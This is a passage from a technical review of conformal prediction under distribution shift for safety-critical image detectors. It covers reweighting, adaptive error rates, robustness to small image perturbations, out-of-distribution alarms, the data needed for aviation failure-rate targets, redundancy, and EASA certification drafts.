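Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration images come from the new conditions and the other 200 are older images with δᵢ = 0.5, so that dᵢ is at most 0.75 for each. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 15 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the older images to 0.1 cuts the possible loss to 1.8 points. The formula has no advantage when all the calibration images come from the same wrong distribution. At δ = 0.05, it gives a possible loss of almost 10 points, compared with five under the simple bound.

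The engineers must choose the weights without looking at the errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that unequal weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, but usually widen the intervals. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to graded losses, such as the share of a signal that falls outside a predicted box.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

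Engineers can recover the full 1 − α guarantee if they know exactly how the inputs have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, consider a case where some inputs become more common and others rarer, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio,

w(x) = (probability density of x in use) / (probability density of x in calibration).

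When a new input x arrives, calibration case i receives the share

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the infinite error receives the rest. These shares replace the 1/(n + 1) of the ordinary rank argument. If someone saw all n + 1 cases without knowing which was the new one, the probability that it was case i would be proportional to w(Xᵢ).

In the earlier example, a tenth of the signals appeared at night, and the margin covered 94% of daytime signals and 54% of night-time ones. On a line where half the signals appear at night, coverage would fall to 74%. Reweighting gives each daytime image a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night-time image a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one night-time image counts as much as nine daytime ones. This produces a larger margin, which restores 90% coverage for the new mixture, but still only as an average over day and night.

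Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer images. A common estimate of the effective number is

(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

For 900 daytime and 100 night-time images, this gives 360, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 360 equally weighted images.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. They created a shift by drawing test cases unevenly, so they knew the true ratio, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data.

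| Method | Test data | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | No shift | 90.2 |
| Ordinary split conformal | Shifted | 82.2 |
| Reweighted, true ratio | Shifted | 90.8 |
| Reweighted, estimated ratio | Shifted | 91.0 |

To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input is new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). This method needs no labels for the new inputs, so it would suit a railway company with plenty of unlabelled video from its trains.

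Estimating the weights would be much harder with whole images than with five variables. A good classifier could probably tell LARD's synthetic runways from real ones almost every time, which would make p close to 1 and the weights enormous. Even in the wing test, one type of classifier returned a probability of exactly 1 for some inputs in about 2% of cases, and the researchers had to cap it at 0.99. When a simpler variable drives the change, they suggest basing the weights on that variable instead. If only the lighting differs between two lines, for example, engineers can weight the images by time of day.

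Reweighting fails if the relation between input and answer changes. A gas customer who installs a second furnace will use more gas in the same weather, and weighting past winters by temperature cannot correct for that. Reweighting also fails when the new inputs include some that could never have appeared in calibration, because the ratio would then divide by zero. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the error rate for a single calibration set. It uses a simpler margin that leaves out the new case's weight, and shows that the original margin is at least as large, so any upper limit on the simpler margin's error rate also applies to the original's.

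### Giving recent data more weight

For data that arrive in order, such as electricity use, engineers can give older cases smaller weights. The most recent case gets a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. Engineers need to know only that recent cases are a better guide to the next one than older cases are, not how the distribution is changing.

Barber and colleagues applied their bound to two simple patterns of change. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation distance with each case, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changed suddenly k cases ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. A smaller ρ reduces both losses but gives substantial weight to fewer errors. The infinite error has at least 1 − ρ of the total weight, so a target error rate below 1 − ρ gives an infinite margin, even with unlimited data.

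| ρ | Lowest error rate with a finite margin | Largest loss if ε = 0.0001 | Cases after a sudden change before the loss is below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2 points | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 20 points | 2,995 |

A strict target therefore needs a long memory, which is useful only if conditions change very slowly.

Barber and colleagues and PUNCC's developers both tested such weights on half-hourly records of electricity transfers between New South Wales and Victoria in the late 1990s. Barber and colleagues used 3,444 morning records, a 90% target and ρ = 0.99. For comparison, they repeated the test with the records in random order, which makes them exchangeable.

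| Method | Coverage, original order (%) | Interval width | Coverage, random order (%) | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2 | 0.565 | 89.9 | 0.639 |
| Weighted errors | 89.0 | 0.606 | 90.8 | 0.652 |
| Weighted errors and weighted model fitting | 89.3 | 0.527 | 90.8 | 0.663 |

When the records were in random order, all three methods came close to 90% coverage, so changes over time caused the ordinary method's shortfall. Its coverage dropped in the middle of the period, when the transfers were harder to predict, and later recovered. Weighting only the errors widened the intervals. When recent records were also given more weight in fitting the model, its predictions improved and the intervals became narrower than the ordinary ones.

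Mendil and colleagues ran PUNCC's test at the same 90% target. The ordinary method covered 84% of the transfers, weighted split conformal prediction 89%, and EnbPI, which combines several models, 90%. For the ordinary method, the program refitted the model and recalibrated it on a moving window of data after every new record. Coverage still fell to about 60% over one stretch of 100 records, or about 40 misses where the target rate would give ten. If the misses were independent, chance would typically move the count by about three.

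Coverage of 84% means 60% more misses than the user accepted, though Mendil and colleagues describe it as approximately valid. The two alternatives also lost coverage during the difficult period, but less of it. The weighted method widened its intervals in response. EnbPI kept its intervals at a steady width, and the developers credit its better coverage to a more stable prediction from 20 models. An assessor who saw only the average coverage of 89% and 90% would not know how either method did in the worst week.

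The 2022 study of Air Liquide's gas demand compared several conformal methods on the company's own data. Mendil and colleagues cite it to support their point that a method's performance on a time series depends on the problem and the data. The ranking of methods on Australian electricity data therefore may not hold for French gas customers.

### Adjusting the error rate during operation

Another way to handle drift is to count the misses and correct for them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the ordinary conformal rule with an error rate α(t) that changes after every case:

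α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

where error(t) is 1 if the last prediction set missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès chose, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The method needs no assumption about the data, not even a limit on the shift. If α(t) falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss. α(t) therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps then shows that, after T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

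(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α(1) = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 cases, the share of misses could still be as high as 28%. It can take up to 18,100 cases to come within one percentage point of the target, which is about two years of hourly predictions or 50 years of daily ones. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 1,900 cases, but three misses in a row would then push α(t) from 0.10 to below zero and make the next interval infinite.

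The guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses. A method that returned an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also meet a 90% target, but would be useless. Misses can also cluster, for example during a week-long cold spell. Gibbs and Candès proved a bound on errors at individual times, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three strong assumptions behind it, including a known amount of shift and a model that is never refitted, and concludes that none of them is reasonable in practice. It proposes a version that does not need them.

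Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method by predicting the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measuring coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, coverage around the 2008 financial crisis was far too low with a fixed error rate but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method. They chose the four stocks in their main results because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

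In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, the French researchers Zaffran, Féron and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 35,064 hourly French electricity market prices from 2016 to 2019. The task was to predict all 24 prices for the next day from past prices, the day of the week and the forecast consumption. In their simulations, the adaptive method beat the alternatives when the step size suited the data. They also proved that when the data are exchangeable, and so do not drift, the adaptive method gives less efficient intervals than the ordinary one.

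To avoid choosing a single step size γ, Zaffran and colleagues run several versions with different step sizes and combine their intervals, giving more weight to the versions that have done well so far. Coverage stayed close to the target in their experiments, but they left open whether the combination keeps the long-run guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that small steps adapt slowly and large ones can make coverage unstable, and lists four methods that try to solve this. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) used the French price data to test a method that gives intervals only for selected hours, in this case those that follow a price below 20.

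Adaptive methods can work for energy forecasts because the true answers arrive soon after the predictions. The market publishes its prices, and a gas supplier can measure what a customer used. A train in service normally gets no true answers, so error(t) is unknown and the method cannot update α(t). A company could label a sample of each week's images, but the margin would then respond to last week's conditions.

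### Small and hostile changes to an image

The methods so far deal with changes in how often the system meets each kind of case. A small change to a single image, perhaps one designed by an attacker to make the network fail, is a different threat. Zouzou and colleagues name both such inputs and distribution shift as weaknesses that matter for aircraft systems. Total variation distance doesn't help here, because if an attacker changes every image by an invisible amount, there may be no exact matches between the new images and the old ones, and δ can be 1.

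DEEL researchers instead limit how much a small change can affect the score. A network f has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If the network has constant L and the score changes by at most K times the change in the network's output, then altering an image by a distance of at most ε changes the score by at most LKε. Before the change, the true label has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Afterwards its score is at most q + LKε. Using this higher threshold therefore preserves the guarantee, whatever method the attacker uses.

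*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses a score for which K is 1/(4T), where T is a setting the engineers choose. With L = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the threshold rises by 0.075. If q is 0.80, a label then enters the set when the network rates it at 0.125 or more, instead of 0.20 or more, so the sets become larger.

The increase is this small only because the researchers build their networks to have L = 1. Finding the exact constant of an ordinary deep network is computationally intractable, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives a very loose upper bound. For fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the bound would be over 600 million, so every prediction set would contain every label. Engineers therefore have to plan for this method before training and can't apply it usefully to most existing detectors.

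On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Massena and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage with ε = 0.02. Their sets contained 111 labels on average and covered 97.4% of test images. CAS, a rival method that averages the score over many noisy copies of each image, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for their method. The two methods used different networks, which could explain part of the gap in set size. The researchers also compared the methods on the same network, using ε = 0.03 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. CAS averaged 2.30 labels per set and took 2,615 seconds, while their method averaged 1.89 labels and took 10 seconds.

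If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 allows a change of only about five grey levels out of 255 in one colour of one pixel, with everything else the same. Brightening a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels by one grey level moves it 76 times as far. The guarantee therefore covers small, targeted digital tampering, but not fog, rain or a dirty lens. Even for changes this small, a set of 111 labels would be of little use to a component that has to identify what is in the image.

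Massena and colleagues also offer an audit that keeps the ordinary, smaller sets and calculates how far an attack could reduce their coverage. For each image in a separate evaluation set, a program finds the worst score that any change of size ε could cause. It then counts how many true labels would stay in their sets and corrects the count for sampling error. The result holds for every ε at once and for the calibration set in hand, with a confidence that the researchers set at 99.99%. The proof draws on the 2020 work on braking distances. The researchers also found an error in an earlier guarantee of this kind, whose proof treated a value calculated from the calibration data as fixed in advance.

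The experiments cover only classifiers. The same reasoning would apply to a railway or runway detector. Engineers would add Lε to each side of the box, but they would first need a detector with a small, proven L.

### Combining the bounds

Real shifts often include both slight changes to most images and large changes to a few. Massena and colleagues point to a 2025 framework by Aolaritei, Jordan and co-authors that covers both, using a measure called the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. The idea follows from the two earlier bounds. Suppose new conditions raise scores by at most c, except in a share r of cases, where scores may change by any amount. A threshold of q + c then has coverage of at least 1 − α − r. With α = 0.10 and r = 0.05, this is 85%, the same as the simple bound, but it also allows the scores of the remaining images to rise by up to c.

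The deployed system can also cause the shift itself, as when a supplier's forecasts affect its deliveries, which then affect its customers' later demand. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers the case where engineers collect calibration data while one model is in use and then replace that model with another. Coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the data distributions that arise under the two models. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data, a minor update should reduce coverage only slightly. The full guarantee still requires calibration data collected with the final model in use.

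All these results assume a limit on the shift, and the calibration data cannot supply that limit. Someone has to use knowledge of the railway or labelled images of the new conditions to argue that r is at most 0.05.

### Conditions absent from all the data

Suppose a railway installs a new type of signal that appears in none of the images. The distance δ for such signals is 1, so the simple bound guarantees no coverage. Their likelihood ratio has a zero denominator, and there is no reason to give any of the older images a high weight. An adaptive method could react only after it had missed some of the new signals and someone had reported the misses. Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage for a case from an entirely new distribution without further assumptions.

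The remaining defence is to recognise that an image is unfamiliar and not use the prediction. An out-of-distribution alarm gives each image an anomaly score, for example the distance between the network's internal description of it and the nearest description among the training images. Conformal prediction can set the alarm's threshold. With n normal images that took no part in building the score, the program calculates

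p = (1 + number of normal images with a score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and raises the alarm if p is at most 0.01. With 999 normal images, this happens when no more than nine of them look as unusual as the new one. By the rank argument, an image that is exchangeable with the normal ones triggers the alarm with a probability of at most 1%. Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, use the method in particle physics, where it turns any anomaly score into a test with a controlled rate of false alarms.

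Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, because a camera that takes ten images a second would produce about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would reduce that number, but neighbouring frames resemble one another, so engineers can't calculate the new rate by multiplying the probabilities. Under normal conditions, the alarm can reduce coverage only slightly. If it rejects 1% of normal images, an error rate of 10% over all of them can rise to at most 10.1% among those it accepts.

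The guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off on normal images, but not how often it misses new conditions. The network may barely distinguish a new signal from a familiar one, and could then place its box badly without triggering the alarm. Engineers can test the alarm on snow, smoke or foreign signals that they left out of the normal data, but the result applies only to those conditions. If 1% of images in service showed something new and the alarm caught 80% of those, one image in 500 would pass through with no bound on its error. Engineers cannot estimate either percentage from the calibration set.

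## How low an error rate can conformal prediction certify?

Even if conditions in service match the calibration data, the amount of calibration data limits how low an error rate conformal prediction can support. The French trials used an error rate of 0.1 for railway signals and 0.3 for runways, counted per detected object or per image. For the most serious failures, aviation authorities ask for a failure rate of about one in a billion per flight hour. To compare the two, an engineer has to convert the trial rates into rates per flight hour, and the result depends on how the errors cluster in time.

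### Where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from

The European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in the accompanying guidance rather than in the rule itself; both are in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS-25 Amendment 24*. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes had led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million hours from all the systems of a new design together. They then assumed, arbitrarily according to the guidance, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, which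 is one per billion hours.

The figure therefore applies to one failure condition of the whole aircraft, averaged over flight hours. It does not apply directly to a component such as a neural network, let alone to one image. The US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), specifies a probability "on the order of" one in a billion, though the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times higher. The guidance also states that a calculation alone is generally insufficient.

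### How much data each target needs

Split conformal prediction gives a finite margin only if the position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is no greater than n. This requires

α ≥ 1/(n + 1),

which Lindemann and colleagues write as n ≥ (1 − α)/α. An error rate of 0.001 takes 999 calibration cases, and one in a billion takes 999,999,999. With so few cases for the target, the margin is simply the largest error in the calibration set, so one badly labelled image could determine it.

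Testing without conformal prediction has a similar limit. Suppose engineers freeze a system and test it on n independent cases without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate were e, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 999 cases, that is about 0.3%.

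Conformal prediction gives an error rate of 0.1% with 999 cases only because that rate is an average over calibration sets. About 37% of calibration sets of that size would give a margin with a true error rate above 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, the engineers need 2,995 cases, the same number as in the test without failures.

The table applies both calculations to the FAA's four levels of severity. It treats each flight hour as one independent case, and the last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

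| Severity of failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Hours for a finite margin | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time the fleet needs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | About 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | About 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | About 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | About 3 billion | 10,000 years |

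A manufacturer could conceivably collect enough data to certify the error rate allowed for major failures, for instance by recording a new system's outputs on aircraft that do not yet act on them. Someone would still have to establish the correct output for every hour recorded. No realistic amount of flying would provide enough data for hazardous or catastrophic failures, and the braking study's 181,000 simulated cases would also be far too few.

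### From images to flight hours

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, but these provide less information than 36,000 independent images would. Successive images show nearly the same scene, so if low sun hides the edge of a runway in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

Consider a landing system with the following properties:

- Each flight lasts two hours and includes one landing.
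- The camera guides the aircraft for the last 60 seconds, which gives 600 images.
- The enlarged box cuts off part of the runway on one image in 1,000.
- The system can ride out a few bad images but fails dangerously after ten in a row.

On average, 0.6 images per landing are bad, however the errors cluster. The number of dangerous failures depends entirely on the clustering.

| How the bad images occur | Dangerous failures per landing | Per flight hour |
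|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | Less than 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | Less than 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| On all 600 images of one landing in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| In separate runs of ten | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The first row multiplies 0.001 by itself ten times, then multiplies the result by the 591 places in a landing where a run of ten could start. This gives a rate far below the one-in-a-billion target, but it assumes that errors in different images are independent, which is not true of video. The last row is the worst case, because ten bad images are the fewest that can cause a dangerous failure, and its rate is above the target. The error rate per image does not show which row is closest to the truth. Engineers also cannot treat 0.001 per image as 0.001 per landing, which would be correct only in the second row.

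The engineers can avoid the conversion if they treat each landing as one case and score it by the smallest margin at which no ten images in a row fail. With 999 landings, the lowest error rate with a finite margin is 0.001 per landing, or 0.0005 per flight hour. A rate of one in a billion per flight hour corresponds to two in a billion per landing, and a finite margin at that rate requires 499,999,999 landings. An airport with 500 landings a day would need more than 2,700 years to record that many.

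Researchers in robotics often define their cases this way. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats a robot's whole trajectory as one sample, so that the data are independent, and generates the trajectories in a simulator. Simulation makes very large samples practical. If one landing took a second to compute, 1,000 processors could produce 500 million in six days. But the guarantee would then apply only to simulated landings. Under the simple bound for distribution shift, the error rate in service could be higher by as much as the total variation distance between simulated and real landings. A distance of one in a million would allow 500 times the target rate, and nobody can show that a simulator is that accurate.

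Industry has not settled how to make the conversion either. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes judging a network by its exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error exceeds a threshold. He discusses converting this rate into a probability of failure per flight hour as a future development.

### What redundancy can and cannot do

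Because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, designers of critical systems already provide more than one channel, such as a second sensor with its own software. If three channels each fail independently on one landing in 1,000, all three fail together on one landing in a billion, which is half the rate the target allows for the two-hour flight. Only 999 calibration landings are enough to give each channel a finite margin at an error rate of one in 1,000.

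The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Fog can obscure the view of three cameras at once, and three networks trained on the same images may all fail on the same unusual runway. Suppose 1% of each channel's failures come from conditions that make all three fail. The system then fails on at least one landing in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate for independent channels. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would not lower that minimum. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from the three error rates only that the system fails no more often than its best channel.

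Engineers can't easily measure independence to the accuracy they need. The probability that two channels both fail is

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the first factor is 0.001 and the target is two in a billion, the second must be at most two in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers would need to observe about 1.5 million landings on which the first channel failed but the second did not. If the first channel fails once in 1,000 landings, that takes 1.5 billion landings in total, as many as testing the complete system would. The case for independence therefore has to come mostly from the design, for example pairing a camera with a sensor that fog does not affect. The FAA asks applicants to consider multiple failures from a common cause and to pay special attention to events that could damage more than one redundant channel.

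Combining similar models can improve safety very little, as an experiment with learned driving controllers shows. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five models, differing only in their random starting parameters, to take over from an unsafe controller during a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. Over 50 runs each, the models crashed or left the road in 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% of cases. If they failed independently and one good model were enough to save a run, a combined system would fail about once in 1.2 million runs. The actual combination, which followed whichever model predicted the safest outcome, failed in 4% of runs. It performed well despite the one poor model, but it could not identify which model was right and did not beat the best one.

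### Coppola and Mazo's objection

Conformal margins and failure rates are easy to confuse because both involve a small probability and a stated confidence. Engineers who study learned controllers often simulate a system many times and count the failures to support claims such as "it fails in at most 1% of runs, with 99% confidence." In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three papers incorrectly derived such claims from conformal prediction. These are the simulation study by Vincent and colleagues and two 2024 papers, one by Lin and Bansal and the other by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal. All three use the form of conformal prediction whose guarantee holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular calibration set used.

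Coppola and Mazo use an example with two calibration runs to explain the problem. A safe run gets a score of 0 and an unsafe run a score of 1. With an error rate of 0.8, the conformal rule takes the score in position ⌈3 × 0.2⌉ = 1, the smaller of the two. If at least one run was safe, that score is 0 and the prediction set for the next run contains only "safe". If both were unsafe, the score is 1 and the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", so the set cannot be wrong.

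For these settings, Vovk's theorem guarantees with confidence E² that the set misses at most a share E of future runs. With E = 0.9, the confidence is 81%. Suppose the engineers observe one safe run and one unsafe run, so the set contains only "safe". They might too quickly conclude, with 81% confidence, that the system fails in at most 90% of runs.

If the system's true failure rate is 95%, this conclusion is false every time the engineers get that set. The theorem still holds because both calibration runs fail with probability 0.95², about 90%, and the set then contains both answers. The method reaches its promised confidence by giving this uninformative answer often enough. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the guarantee describes how often the method produces an adequate set, not how often the system fails.

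The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than they draw from it. The engineers could decide beforehand to report "at most 90%" when the set contains only "safe", and to report no limit when it contains both answers. If the true failure rate is 90% or less, their report is always correct. If the rate is higher, the report is correct whenever both runs fail, which happens more than 81% of the time. The rule is therefore a valid confidence bound, though a crude one, since the report is the same for one failure as for none. Any confidence bound can be wrong when it gives a definite limit, because the confidence level applies to the procedure, not to any single result.

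Coppola and Mazo's other objection is harder to answer. The theorem requires the engineers to fix the error rate before seeing the calibration data, but Lin and Bansal calculate it from the number of failures they observe. Tabbara and colleagues do the same in their proof, setting the error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1) when k of N runs fail. This rate depends on the runs that the guarantee is supposed to average over.

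### The binomial alternative, and a partial reply

Statistics has a standard answer to the question these papers ask. If a fixed system fails k times in n independent runs, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is the value of e for which

Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a binomial confidence interval from 1934, and with no failures it reduces to the 3/n bound. The combined driving system above failed twice in 50 runs, so its failure rate could be as high as 12%.

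The three criticised groups do not appear to have replied in print. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) come closest to a reply in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. They agree that Lin and Bansal's step is incorrect but show how to repair it. They prove conformal bounds for every possible number of failures at once, so the bound also holds for the number the engineers observe. To do this, they divide the accepted risk of a wrong bound among all n + 1 possible counts, which loosens the bound. In a test on a simulated oscillator, the repaired method's bound on the failure rate averaged 2.80% over 50 trials with 1,500 samples, compared with 2.26% for the binomial method. With 15,000 samples, the averages were 0.84% and 0.73%.

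Their derivation implies that the criticised papers' numbers may still be right, because inserting the observed number of failures into the conformal formula without the correction gives the same result as the binomial bound. The binomial argument justifies that number as a limit on the fixed system's failure rate, but the conformal argument does not. An assessor who finds such a figure in a safety file could therefore accept it if the runs were independent, but should ask the applicant to replace the proof.

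### When to use each method

A binomial interval suits a finished system and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the aircraft stayed on its approach path. It is calculated from a count of the failures that matter to the certifier, and these need not include every bounding box that misses one pixel of a runway.

A conformal margin suits an earlier stage, when engineers can still enlarge the model's predictions and need to know by how much. They could learn from a binomial test only that the original railway boxes nearly always cut off part of the signal. Dietrich and colleagues similarly find conformal prediction useful for adjusting a poor initial prediction, but generally prefer other methods for bounding a failure rate.

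Engineers can use the two in sequence, by calibrating the margin on one set of cases, freezing the system and then testing it on fresh ones. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the box misses at most 1% of signals, and have 1,000 independent test cases. Under the binomial formula, they can accept up to four misses, which give an upper limit of 0.91%, while five would give 1.05%. A margin with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time, one with a rate of 0.5% about 44%, and one with a rate of 0.2% about 95%. The engineers should therefore calibrate for an error rate considerably lower than the one they want to demonstrate, and accept the wider boxes that result.

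## Where does conformal evidence fit in an approval file?

An applicant who has calibrated a margin, frozen the system and tested it on fresh cases still has to show which requirement this evidence meets. For machine learning in European aviation, those requirements are mostly drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing a technical standard with its American counterpart, SAE International. Railways have older safety standards, but engineers designed them for conventional software.

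### Aviation's draft rules

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work alongside a person and make some decisions automatically under human oversight (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not yet definitive guidance. But the agency can apply it to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, which records how the project will handle a question the ordinary rules do not settle. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects.

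EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

The regulations are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice proposing general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to each branch of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first notice had closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September.

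The joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US regulator, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish a companion document of supporting information by the end of June 2027.

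### Which objectives a conformal result could help to meet

EASA's concept paper gives each objective a code. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), a set of slides from a research project for EASA, lists the objectives for learned models. Several concern generalisation, a model's ability to perform as well on new data as it did in development.

| EASA objective | What a conformal result can contribute | What the applicant still has to supply |
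|---|---|---|
| LM-04: provide quantifiable guarantees of generalisation | A limit on how often the prediction set misses the truth | A stated confidence for the calibration set actually used |
| LM-09: evaluate the trained model on test data | Coverage and the size of the sets | Missed objects and false detections |
| LM-14: verify the anticipated bounds on test data | A definite figure that the test can contradict | Fresh cases that played no part in calibration |
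| LM-13: verify robustness in adverse conditions | A separate margin for each condition with enough data | Tests in conditions that the calibration data lack |
| DM-08: verify that the data sets are appropriate | Nothing, since the method assumes this | Evidence about how the engineers collected the data |

LM-04 is the closest match, because EASA allows applicants to use such guarantees in the system's safety assessment. However, a conformal result limits the errors of the detector and its margin together, so if another component uses the original boxes, the result does not apply to them.

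None of the objectives in the table mentions conformal prediction, and neither does the September paper in which EASA (2026) explains its approach to other aviation authorities. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. Applicants can therefore propose conformal prediction, but they can't cite a text that accepts it.

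EASA's concept paper treats uncertainty more generally, listing the sources of uncertainty particular to machine learning among the main challenges it addresses. For systems already in service, the September paper suggests that authorities ask how the applicant will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour. A frozen margin detects none of these. To check that the margin still holds, the operator has to collect new cases, label some of them and count the misses.

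### What MLEAP concluded about guarantees

EASA managed the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting its learning objectives. The EU funded it with about €1.5 million from May 2022 to May 2024. The consortium was Airbus Protect (a safety consultancy), Numalis (a French company specialising in formal methods for AI) and LNE (France's national laboratory for measurement and testing). EASA (2024) said the findings would support its rulemaking and its contribution to ED-324.

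*MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) covers three aviation examples: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and steering drones away from other aircraft. It also reviews learning theory's bounds on the gap between errors in training and errors on new data, and lists misunderstanding of these bounds among the significant pitfalls in current practice. Some of the measures use the size of a network's parameters to predict how well it will generalise. Some of those correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who relied on one could prefer the worse network.

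Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because it does not use the model's parameters. It counts errors on data held out from training. But the count is useful only if those data represent the conditions of use. The MLEAP team drew on more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate even some of these factors. Galibert and colleagues conclude that the methods help to structure an assessment but give imprecise information, so experts still have to interpret the results carefully.

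No tool in the study could measure how well a dataset represents service conditions. This matters more for conformal prediction than the problem with the bounds does, because applicants already have to justify exchangeability by how they collected the data.

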